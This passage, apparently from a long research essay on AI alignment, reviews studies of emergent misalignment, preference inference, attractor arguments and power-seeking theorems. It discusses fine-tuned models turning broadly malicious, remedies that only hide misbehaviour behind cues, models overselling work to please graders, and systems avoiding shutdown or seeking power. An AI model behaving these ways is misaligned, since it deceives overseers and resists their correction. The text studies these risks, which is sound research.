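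Latent variables also belong to a particular person's model of the world, and another model may have no counterpart for them. For example, someone may care deeply about what a dead grandparent's ghost would think. An accurate machine model of the world will contain no ghost, and it isn't obvious which real thing the person would accept as a substitute. Many ordinary values could have a milder form of this problem if, say, "dignity" turned out to cover several unrelated things.

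Language models probably have an advantage here over a system trained only on camera images, which might never form a concept of betrayal. People write about latent variables such as betrayal all the time, so a network trained on novels, court records and advice columns must represent betrayal fairly well to predict the next word. K(V|W) may therefore well be small for the values people discuss. This is less clear for values that nobody has put into words, or for situations that people haven't yet met. The difficulty is close to the value generalisation problem that de Font-Reaulx describes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, where an AI has to predict much of what people care about from a limited sample because their actions can't demonstrate all of it.

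### Telling wants from mistakes

One might hope that a good enough learner could work out what people want by watching them and choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it could not. In their framework a person has a reward function R, which represents what they want, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all their biases. Together these produce the person's policy π, the full list of what they would do in every situation:

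p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and has to split it into p and R. Suppose Sam buys a lottery ticket every Friday. All the explanations below predict exactly that.

| What Sam wants | How Sam chooses | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| More money | Pursues it, but overrates long odds | (p, R) |
| Less money | Gets it backwards, and acts as the first Sam would | (−p, −R) |
| To do whatever he in fact does | Takes the most rewarding action at each moment | (p_g, R_π) |
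| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine whatever the reward | (p_π, 0) |

Observing Sam on more Fridays wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what he would do in every possible situation, and the explanations still predict the same behaviour. Without some assumption about how Sam plans, any reward function can fit his behaviour. Whatever a machine does on his behalf, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

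Preferring the shortest explanation does not rule out the two empty explanations at the bottom of the table, because both are close to the minimum length. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce π, since running p on R gives π, so no pair can be much shorter than π itself. Both empty explanations consist of π plus a few extra instructions. The last one adds "ignore the reward and do π". The one above it adds "give 1 point for the action in π and 0 for any other, then take the highest". If π takes 1,000 bits and the extra instructions take 30, each empty explanation takes 1,030 bits.

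The explanation most people would give is probably longer. It has to record how strongly Sam overrates long odds, in which circumstances, and by whose standard this counts as an error. If that brought the total to 1,300 bits, the simplicity prior would favour an empty explanation by a factor of 2^270. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual explanation is longer, but they don't prove it. They point to experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Any full account of people's biases needs many such details. They also note that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and that some change their minds when they hear an argument.

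The backwards Sam is a separate problem. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes two minus signs, so the two descriptions differ in length by only a few bits. Even ten bits would make one explanation about a thousand times likelier, but the choice of language determines the size of the difference and which description is shorter. A machine that guessed wrong would pursue the opposite of what Sam wanted.

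The result depends on the description language too, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. In a language that encoded the sensible explanation as "0", that explanation would be the simplest. They set such languages aside as unreasonable, but a network trained on human text may resemble one. People constantly sort each other's behaviour into wants and mistakes ("he regretted it by Saturday", "she misread the sign"), and a model has to learn how they do it to predict what they write. Armstrong and Mindermann think people can only do this because they share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs, not learned from observation, that people are likely to want certain things and behave roughly rationally. A language model can learn those assumptions as facts about people.

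A model that has learned what people value won't necessarily adopt those values. Raters who prefer confident summaries may like confidence itself, or they may want accuracy and mistake confidence for it. A model can correctly predict that most people would call this a mistake, but training still has to make it pursue the accuracy that raters want rather than the confidence they reward. The result is therefore a strong objection to learning values from behaviour with no further assumptions, but a much weaker objection to using a pretrained model's existing understanding of people.

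### What people inherit

Every child acquires values without a complete specification. The human genome has about three billion letters, which at two bits each come to 750 megabytes for the entire body. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites Byrnes as saying that the "steering system" in the brainstem would take thousands of lines of pseudocode. Five thousand lines of 40 characters would be about 1.6 million bits, or 200 kilobytes. If so little is enough for a child, a developer may not need much either. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* similarly argues that the way human values form is "not that complex", and looks for ways to guide a similar process in AI systems.

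The post on bottlenecks goes further and claims that values are learnable only because evolution squeezed motivation through a narrow channel. It relies on a formula by Abbeel and Ng for the number m of demonstrations from which a learner can infer a reward made of k features:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here ε is the tolerated error, δ is the chance of failure, and γ sets how far ahead the demonstrator plans. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a horizon of about 100 steps, the formula gives about 120 million demonstrations for ten features and about 21 billion for a thousand. The post concludes that alignment would be hopeless if it took that many. But the formula shows only that this many demonstrations are enough, not that a learner with fewer must fail. It also leaves out prior knowledge about people, so it hardly applies to a pretrained model.

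A commenter on the post raised a more basic objection to inferring simple values from a simple genome. A mind's values depend on its experience as well as its reward circuitry, and experience contains a vast amount of information. If G is the inborn drives, L the brain's way of learning and E a person's upbringing and surroundings, the genome argument establishes only that

K(V | L, E) ≤ K(G) + c

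So a short G is enough for a learner with a human brain and a human childhood. A language model has a different learning algorithm, and it learns from written accounts of millions of childhoods instead of living through one. Those accounts might be a good substitute, but we can't tell from the genome whether they are.

The comparison also makes evolution look more successful than it was. Whatever values a child ends up with count as human values, so the genome never had to produce values that someone had chosen beforehand. The one thing natural selection did favour was leaving descendants, and evolution failed to instil that as a goal, as the example of contraceptives shows. A developer who copied the method might well get rich and stable values from a short specification, but not the values they wanted.

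### Rogero's two routes

Rogero describes two ways of giving a system human values. Writing them in requires supplying all of K(V), while giving the system a motive to infer them requires only a pointer. Arbital, in a passage that Barnett quotes, accepts that a rule which yields people's values once a system has taken in all the evidence could plausibly be much shorter than the values themselves. It adds that, as of 2017, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for such a rule.

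Rogero invites readers to suggest other routes, and there seem to be at least two. In one, which resembles an upbringing, developers reward good conduct directly and hope that the system comes to be motivated by a concept it already has, without anyone writing that concept down or telling the system to investigate it. This is closer to current practice than either of Rogero's routes. He complains that human behaviour is a muddled product of conflicting drives. That would be a serious problem for a system that merely copied behaviour, but less serious for one that had acquired the ideals people use to criticise their own behaviour.

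The other is to aim for something less than human values. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* considers this possibility. His broader project looks for enough control over AI systems' motivations and options that people can safely use their labour, and a system could meet that standard without sharing all of our values. Rogero expects any substitute worth having, including corrigibility, to be a small target as well. Whether it is also hard to instil depends on what the model already knows. A commenter in Barnett's thread argued that concepts such as corrigibility and low impact play no part in everyday life and so aren't in the training data. The reply was that people do write about them, and that corrigibility is largely an elaboration of "keep doing what these people say". Today's models can certainly explain the idea. A pointer to corrigibility might be as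 easy to instil as a pointer to goodness, but a pointer to "looks obedient to whoever is checking" might be just as easy.

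## Which goals fine-tuning prefers

A pointer to goodness and a pointer to the appearance of goodness may be equally short, so we can't predict from their length in bits which one training will produce. An experiment can show which of two rules training favours if both fit the training data but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Emergent misalignment is a well-studied example, although both of its rules are bad.

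In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model went on to argue that AI should enslave humans and to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. The team found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48, according to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). When Betley's team presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, so the code alone was not the cause, and what it implied about the writer's intentions seems to have mattered.

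Later researchers used bad advice instead of code, which makes the two rules easier to see. A model trained only on harmful answers to medical questions could learn "give bad medical advice" or "behave badly". Both rules fit every example, and no example comes from outside medicine, so the model's answers about money or politics show its inductive bias, its tendency to settle on one solution when several fit.

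### Training a model to be bad only at medicine

In 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to around 40% of general ones. For comparison, they tried to train a model to give bad advice only on medical questions, but mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up just a sixth of the data, and below that share it learned neither behaviour well. Misaligned answers to general questions fell to zero only when they diluted the bad advice to one part in twelve, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

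A penalty on changes outside medicine did work. The researchers trained the model to minimise

loss on bad medical answers + λ × (KL divergence from the original model on other subjects)

KL divergence measures how much two models' predicted probabilities differ, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes this difference. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. With a weaker penalty, some models only looked narrow. They gave no misaligned general answers at first, but began to when the researchers scaled up the changes from fine-tuning.

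The model could therefore learn the narrow rule, and it gave bad medical advice about as well as the broadly misaligned model did. To find out why ordinary training didn't produce the narrow rule, the team compared narrow and broad solutions in three set-ups. In one, they trained a single vector and added it to the model's internal activity. In the other two, they trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and left the original weights unchanged.

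They first measured efficiency, meaning how low a loss a solution reaches with a small change in parameters. They multiplied each solution's parameters by a range of factors and recorded the training loss for each factor. The broad solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one ever did, typically with a smaller change.

They also measured stability, or how slowly the loss rises when someone adds noise. If x is the learned change and y is a random change at right angles to it, the disturbed version is

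x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

With ε = 0, x stays the same, and with ε = 0.6, the new version is 0.8x + 0.6y. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. Finally, the team took models that had learned the narrow rule and continued training them on the same medical data without the penalty. The models became broadly misaligned again.

### Why a condition is expensive

Oddly, the broad rule scored better on the medical data itself. "Behave badly" might be simpler than "behave badly if the question is medical", but that doesn't explain why it would predict bad medical answers more accurately. Turner suggested that the narrow model has to detect whether a question is medical, and is penalized heavily when it fails to.

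The reason is that the loss is logarithmic. Suppose a broadly bad model always gives the next word of the harmful answer a probability of 0.6, which costs 0.74 bits. A narrow model gives it 0.7 when its detector works, which costs only 0.51 bits. But when the detector misses, the model reverts to its usual good behaviour and gives the harmful word a probability of 0.001, which costs nearly 10 bits. If this happens 5% of the time, the narrow model's average cost is

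0.95 × 0.51 + 0.05 × 9.97 ≈ 0.99 bits

The narrow model is better on 19 words out of 20 but worse overall. With these numbers, it would have to miss less than about 2.4% of the time to be better overall.

One reader objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions and could err on the side of treating a question as medical. That would lead to some bad advice about diet or exercise, but not to praise for dictators. The objection seems right about a mature detector, but it is weaker when the model is still learning to connect the detector to its behaviour. The same reader suggested that the model may just learn a good version of a simpler rule sooner. Turner presented his account only as a possible explanation.

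There is also a more basic reason not to expect the model to learn a condition. Every training question is medical, so a detector for medical questions can never lower the loss, and would raise it if it misfired. The penalty changed this by raising the loss when the model misbehaved outside medicine. Another reader reported that it takes less data and training time to change a model's "personality", for example by making it more helpful, than to teach it an arbitrary condition, such as giving good answers only after a password.

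Models can still learn to limit a behaviour to certain conditions when the training data favour it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which some remedies for emergent misalignment only hid it. The treated models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. A condition may also be easier to learn when it matches a division that the model already makes. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained models under a particular opening instruction and tested whether the new behaviour spread beyond it. In one experiment, they first trained the model under that instruction to respond as it normally would to 8,000 pieces of ordinary web text. The behaviours they taught it afterwards spread more widely.

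These results are relevant to the programming model that is honest only when someone will check. Training on checked cases alone does little to teach a model that condition. If training also includes unchecked cases where overselling earns a higher score, it rewards the condition. A model that aims to please the grader doesn't need a separate condition, because pleasing the grader is also a general trait, and it leads to different behaviour when the grader is careless.

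### How broad the broad rule is

Turner and Soligo's team had to add a penalty to get the narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach a less harmful solution by changing only the learning schedule, which sets the size of the training steps over time. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with two kinds of schedule. One gradually reduced the step size, with or without restarts, and the other repeatedly raised and lowered it. A run that had found a narrow solution would have combined low training loss with good general behaviour.

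On 320 questions about harmful subjects, no run with a lower loss scored more than about 1.5 points out of 100 above a run with a higher loss for alignment, or 2.1 for harmlessness. Runs that fitted the financial advice better were usually more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.84 between training loss and alignment score. With only 24 questions, the largest gaps were 16 or 17 points, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the small sample. Their results agree with the earlier finding that ordinary training tends to produce the broad solution, but they tried only one combination of model and dataset in this part of the study. They also acknowledge that different schedules may have led to different solutions that were all broadly misaligned.

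However, "behave badly" is too simple a description of what these models learn. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, ran 822 user prompts through models before fine-tuning and measured how far each prompt's internal representation was from the average for the training data. The further away it was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. The researchers averaged answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer of each network, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts. But it appeared at many layers, and it suggests that misbehaviour decreases with distance from the training data rather than appearing equally across all prompts.

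The format of the training data also matters. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code containing the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as answers to people seeking advice. Changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, and advice data had more effect than code data. This fits the finding about distance, since the test questions are conversational.

The same researchers dispute the popular explanation that the model adopts an evil persona. When they told models to act evil, the harmfulness of the answers had no consistent relationship with distance from the training data. They also looked for a single direction in the network's activity that controls misalignment. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction extracted from that same model cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing one extracted from a model trained on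 insecure code raised them to 15.3%.

Nadaf, who studied a single 14-billion-parameter model, found more in common between subjects. He had the model process identical answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The resulting differences in internal activity overlapped across four domains, including code, about 657 times as much as expected by chance. This shared structure existed before any bad fine-tuning. When he blocked it throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking a random structure of the same size had no effect. Adding the shared structure to the model without the bad fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

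Blocking the structure also removed the bad advice that the training data had taught. The model didn't switch to a narrow rule instead, although it may have become unable to give reckless answers on any subject. Nadaf's results and those of Li, Dai and colleagues are compatible if models draw on a shared idea of recklessness but apply it most strongly to questions that resemble their training data. Both sets of results suggest that the broad solution is easy to learn because models have already learned most of it in pretraining.

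### The same lesson in different models

These differences depend on how readily a particular network can express a rule, which is closer to the conditional length K(x|y) than to the abstract description length K(x). K(x) can't account for them because a rule such as "give harmful advice" has the same K(x) whether someone states it in conversation or in code.

Comparisons between models point the same way. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. If r is the rate of a given misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is

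Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5, because the model got worse by half as much as it could have. The average ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to model size. For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained models on the same questions with good answers, and these models showed almost no change.

Some of this spread has other causes. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on capability tests, so part of its score may reflect poorer skill. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture that the adapters could only partly reach, which might explain why training changed it so little. Each combination was trained only once. Even so, most of the other models scored between about 0.2 and 0.3, while Gemma-4-31B scored 0.079, so the same examples evidently affect networks differently. Domingues and colleagues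 call the reason for the broad generalisation contested.

Some bad traits also spread more than others. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports fine-tuning models to show a given character in one subject and testing them in others, including health and car maintenance. Flattery and confident fabrication carried over strongly, while an "evil" character carried over less. Overselling has more in common with flattery and fabrication than with malice, so it may carry over strongly too.

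### Whether good behaviour spreads as cheaply

The argument about conditions applies to good behaviour too. "Be honest about medicine" needs a condition that "be honest" does not, so a few narrow examples of honesty might produce a generally honest model. Qureshi calls this possibility "emergent alignment" in a summary of an interview with Owain Evans, who co-discovered emergent misalignment.

Encouragingly, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment in models that fine-tuning had damaged. In a model trained on insecure code, 200 were enough to suppress the misbehaviour completely, far fewer than the thousands often used to cause it. But the model had been well behaved before, so the repair may have revived old behaviour rather than taught anything new.

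Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give another reason for caution. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice, using 6,000 matched pairs of answers, and reproduced emergent misalignment. At first, just 40 safe examples greatly reduced misaligned answers, and further risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the lengths were matched, the rapid repair largely disappeared and the repaired model could be misaligned again. They conclude that the whole phenomenon is more brittle than earlier work implied. However, the difference in length explains the fast and lasting repair, not the original misalignment. The result doesn't directly refute Wang and colleagues, who used different data, but it makes the small number of repair examples harder to interpret.

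A better test would start with a model that isn't already good. In 2025 a student experiment, *some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on good answers to bioethics questions and tested it on environmental policy. Its alignment score rose from 77.6 to 82.4 out of 100 with 6,000 training examples, but an attempt with about 600 failed. The gain is small and might reflect clearer answers as much as better values, since its coherence score also rose. GPT-4o wrote the training answers and graded the results, so the model may partly have learned to write in a way that GPT-4o rates highly.

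*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The researchers started with a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model that they had trained only to be helpful, and which gave unsafe responses more than 90% of the time on their safety tests. They then fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 safety examples from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. Another model had revised the safety answers to follow one of four sets of ethical principles. Even the least successful of the fine-tuned models gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often on a broad safety test. The improvement extended to misinformation or weapons even when the researchers had removed examples of that topic from the training data. Models trained on a wide range of safety examples were safer still.

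Refusing suspicious requests is a fairly simple habit, and a model could do well on such a test without acquiring good values in general. To see whether training had changed more than refusals, Del Pinal and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements about ethics. Models trained on answers that followed consequentialist principles, which judge acts by their results, became more likely to endorse consequentialist statements, even when all their safety examples came from one category. The training therefore did more than teach them to refuse, though a model can endorse a statement without acting on it. Principles of deference to humans carried over least clearly, which is weak evidence against expecting corrigibility to be especially easy to train.

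Training a model on good examples of a skill doesn't necessarily improve its character. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers produced more broad misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones produced some, possibly because any narrow fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) proposes rewarding beneficial traits directly, in the hope that they will generalise across subjects.

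Narrow examples can thus produce broad good behaviour, at least in small models. It is unclear whether models learn it as easily as broad bad behaviour, because neither of the direct tests compared narrow and broad good solutions for efficiency and stability, as Turner and Soligo's team did for bad advice. That comparison would be informative, especially for honesty, because a model with some narrow form of honesty might revert to general honesty under further training on the same examples.

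### Complexity or attraction

The reversion from narrow to broad misalignment fits either of Rogero's two kinds of explanation, length of description or attraction.

One explanation is complexity: the narrow rule is the broad rule plus a condition, which takes extra bits to specify. Under this explanation, the penalty offset the added complexity. Without it, nothing in the data favored the condition, so training discarded it. The narrow solution's lower efficiency fits this explanation well, since it needed a larger change in the weights and performed slightly worse.

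On the attraction reading, broad misalignment is a state that training reaches from different starting points. The models reached it from both ordinary good behaviour and narrow misalignment. The stability results also fit this reading, because a solution that tolerates noise probably has a wide region of similar solutions around it, and training can find a wide region more easily than a narrow one.

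The evidence covers only two starting points, though, and the pull depends on what the training rewards. When the team added the penalty while training a broadly misaligned model, the model eventually became narrowly misaligned. The broad solution also had a lower loss on the medical data, so the reversion to it may have been ordinary loss reduction rather than the result of a special pull. One reader asked whether a path of low loss connects the two solutions or a barrier of high loss separates them. Continued training did move the model from narrow to broad, so any barrier was too low to stop it.

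The two explanations make different predictions when a goal is simple but hard to reach, or complicated but easy to reach from many directions. In these experiments, the broad rule was both simpler for the model and easier to reach, so the results can't show which property mattered more.

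## How training pulls systems towards competence

A ball released anywhere on the slopes of a valley rolls to the bottom. The bottom is an attractor, a state towards which a changing system moves. The slopes are its basin, the set of starting points that lead to it. A ball released beyond the ridge ends up in a different valley. In training, the ball's position stands for the network's weights and its height for the loss. If a basin is wide, training can start from many different weights, or be knocked slightly off course, and still usually reach the same attractor.

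Rogero suspects that competence has a wide basin and human values do not. If so, even if goodness had a shorter description than competence, it could be harder to achieve.

### A toy model

The following model is an invented illustration, not a result from the literature. It has only two quantities to train: the system's competence c, which runs from 0 to 1, and its goal g, a position on a line. The developers want the goal g*. The strength of value supervision, e, sets how much a wrong goal adds to the loss:

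L = (1 − c)² + e(g − g*)²

Gradient descent changes each quantity at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss in that direction, so dc/dt = 2(1 − c) and dg/dt = −2e(g − g*). Both gaps shrink exponentially, but at different rates:

1 − c(t) = (1 − c(0)) · exp(−2t)

g(t) − g* = (g(0) − g*) · exp(−2et)

If e = 0.01, the system learns the goal 100 times more slowly than it gains competence. Suppose both gaps start at 1. By t = 2.3, the competence gap has closed by 99% and the goal gap by less than 5%. The goal gap doesn't close by 99% until t = 230. But the loss has already fallen by 99% at t = 2.3, so a developer who watched only the loss would think training was almost finished. If e = 0, training never changes the goal.

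The loss in this model is shaped like a long trough with steep sides and an almost level floor. Training behaves like a ball that drops quickly to the floor and then moves slowly along it towards g*. When e = 0, the floor is level and the ball stops where it lands.

More training makes up for a weak pull towards the intended goal, but not for a missing one. If the feedback pulls towards a different goal, such as doing whatever raters like, more training brings the system closer to that goal instead. Nothing in the model implies that e would be small, and developers could in principle set it to 1 or 10. The model also assumes that competence and goals don't affect each other, an assumption some pessimists reject.

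### A well with a free parameter

In his 2022 post, Soares argues that good capabilities form something like an attractor well. He says that very different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and that a simple logical structure lies behind those lessons, much as a few laws of arithmetic explain countless facts about pooling and dividing apples. But the well leaves open what the system optimises for, and Soares sees no comparably strong pull towards optimising for what people want.

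Soares gives the example of a fictional team called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems pursue objectives that the operators describe in English. They let certain characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. The team concludes that alignment was easy. Then a system becomes general enough to work well in domains far outside its training, a change Soares calls the "sharp left turn". What it learned about avoiding wishful thinking carries over to those domains, but its willingness to let people shut it down does not.

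The story contains two separate claims. The first is that nothing pulls the goal towards g*, which by itself implies that a system with a good goal would keep it as its competence grew. The second is that growing competence damages earlier alignment training. Whatever its goal, a capable system has reasons to survive, and Soares expects these to override trained habits such as accepting shutdown. To represent this, the toy model would need an extra term that pushes g away from g* as c rises.

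Much therefore depends on whether OpenMind's systems had acquired a goal or only a set of habits. Byrnes describes both sides in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse: An opinionated review*. Optimists say that if a system is robustly motivated to be obedient, that motive can guide it in many kinds of situations. Pessimists ask whether the system has such a motive.

Soares's argument is hard to test in advance. He thinks a model's good answers to moral questions are little evidence either way, and he concedes that people who doubt him now are likely to remain doubtful until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems that pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. But he doesn't specify those thresholds and hopes to recognise them when he sees them.

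### Related claims by Yudkowsky and Rogero

Yudkowsky made similar claims in a 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI, hosted on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In item 21, he argues that questions such as what the environment is like and how to find out have something like a single answer, and that a simple training process readily pushes systems towards it. When a system has a wrong belief, "reality hits back": the system makes wrong predictions, the loss rises and gradient descent fixes the problem. By contrast, he says, many goals are stable under reflection, meaning that a system with one of them would keep it after thinking it over.

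According to item 22, a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated thinking machines work, but alignment has no such core. According to item 23, corrigibility conflicts with reasoning from ends to means, because a machine that has been shut down can't bring anyone coffee. Item 22 is mainly about complexity and item 21 about attraction, so either could be true without the other.

Rogero says it is almost a tautology that processes optimised for general competence tend to become more competent. He adds that modern machine learning seems to show that this kind of optimisation is easier than people thought. He expects that even smart systems trained on human outputs might come to share only some of our subgoals, such as seeking power, and not our kindness or humour. The near-tautology gives no reason to expect competence rather than kindness, because a process optimised for kindness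 would also tend to produce kindness. So the argument depends on the observation about machine learning and on whatever explains it.

Proposed explanations for why training pulls systems towards competence involve three mechanisms: many tasks reward the same skills, competent systems correct their own mistakes, and more competence is useful to systems with very different goals.

### Many tasks reward the same skills

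The Goodfire post on why alignment generalises badly points out that developers never fully understand their own training environments. Labels contain errors, programs contain bugs, and models find strategies that nobody considered. The post argues that models get smarter anyway because general ability lowers almost any loss. For example, a video game might be much harder than its designers expected because the model can send only one token of instructions per frame. The model may learn the game slowly but still get better at staying coherent over long stretches. Even cheating a good checking system can take a lot of persistence and ingenuity.

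Training on many tasks can improve a model's general reasoning much more than it shifts the model's goal. Suppose that each of 100 tasks pushes reasoning up by one unit, and also pushes the goal by one unit in a direction that depends on accidents of the task. The pushes on reasoning add up to 100. If the pushes on the goal are independent and equally likely to go either way, they mostly cancel out, and their typical total is √100, or 10. With 10,000 tasks, the totals would be 10,000 and about 100. But the pushes on the goal may not cancel out if the accidents are related. For example, if every task rewards confident summaries, the pushes towards overselling add up as fast as the pushes towards skill.

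There is some evidence that different tasks lead to the same abilities. Alexander Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) mention in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that computer vision networks reliably learn to detect edges, which implies that edge detectors are useful for a range of tasks. Yudkowsky writes in his list that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because every method for driving red cars also works for blue ones.

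Nothing similar ties skills to a particular goal. A commenter in Barnett's thread imagined developers who want an AI system that plays Atari games well and fills the universe with diamond. Whatever makes the system better at some Atari games will tend to help with others, but it won't make the system care more about diamond. Like the schemers described earlier, the system could make diamond only as a means to another goal, such as calculating digits of pi, and training wouldn't select against that goal.

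However, lessons about values can also spread. Del Pinal and colleagues found that safety training on one category of harmful request made models safer in other categories. So the difference may depend more on how many tasks teach each lesson than on how far the lesson spreads. Almost every mathematics or coding problem exercises reasoning, but grading a problem by its final answer does little to reward honesty. In the toy model, this would make e small without anyone choosing a small value.

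### Competent systems repair their own mistakes

Suppose, as in an example from the Goodfire post, that a quirk in the training data has taught a model that answers to logarithm problems almost always start with the digit 2. The model has also learned a proper method for calculating logarithms, since it has to get the other digits right. When it later needs the base-10 logarithm of 50, which is about 1.699, it might write 2.699. If it checks by raising 10 to that power, it gets 500 instead of 50. If it doesn't check, the error may show up later, when code that depends on the answer fails or a simulated suspension bridge behaves wrongly in a storm. The model can then trace the fault and redo the calculation without assuming that the answer starts with 2.

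A model can correct its own mistakes with almost no help from its trainers. It only needs to be pursuing a goal that the wrong answer prevents it from achieving, to see that its attempt isn't working, and to reason well enough to find the fault. A model that reasoned badly enough would change right answers into wrong ones. Small flaws therefore shrink, but very large ones may not, which gives competence a basin of attraction.

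A deployed model's weights usually stay the same while it works, so it may correct a faulty logarithm one day and make the same mistake the next. The correction can last if the model keeps notes or if developers later train it on transcripts of its work. Reinforcement learning has a broader effect. Attempts in which the model catches its own errors tend to score higher, so training strengthens the habit of checking, which helps with errors the developers never knew about.

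This mechanism seems strongest for long tasks, where a model has many chances to detect errors. It is weaker for errors that don't show up in the result. For example, a model that oversells its work may never run into difficulty because of it, and whether it would try to correct that trait depends on its existing values.

### Almost any goal makes competence useful

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give reasons for the same intermediate aims. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the examples of acquiring tools and resources, and convincing other agents to do what one wants. Skill is an even clearer example, since a system that wants to cure cancer and one that wants to make paperclips would both do better if they were better at chemistry, planning and persuasion. The commenter in Barnett's thread infers that a system with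 half the capabilities will tend to want the rest, but that having half of human values creates no pressure to acquire the other half.

This is a claim about what a system would want, and those wants can affect training only if they influence behaviour. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes one way this could happen with power-seeking, which often leads to useful outcomes that earn reward. Developers who punish the power-seeking they observe could therefore reward power-seeking that is harder to notice. The same reasoning applies to seeking information or practice, but developers usually welcome those.

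In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Discussions of instrumental convergence tend to merge the two. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

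His distinction matters less for competence than for power. Learning a skill such as chemistry rarely requires an agent to give up anything else it cares about, so an agent that sees the skill's use has little reason not to learn it. It therefore seems reasonable to expect capable agents to want more skill without expecting them to seize control of anything.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

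Alexander Turner's team analyzes instrumental convergence mathematically using Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states and actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function R gives each state a number, and an optimal policy chooses the actions that collect the most reward over time, with future rewards discounted by a factor γ per step.

The team defines the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

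POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward that the agent can collect starting from s, and the average E runs over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over its current state. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state that lets the agent choose between two states it can never leave has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

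To see what "most goals" means in the theorems, suppose an agent must end up permanently in one of four states, one of which is shutdown. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4, one to each state. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown in the other 18.

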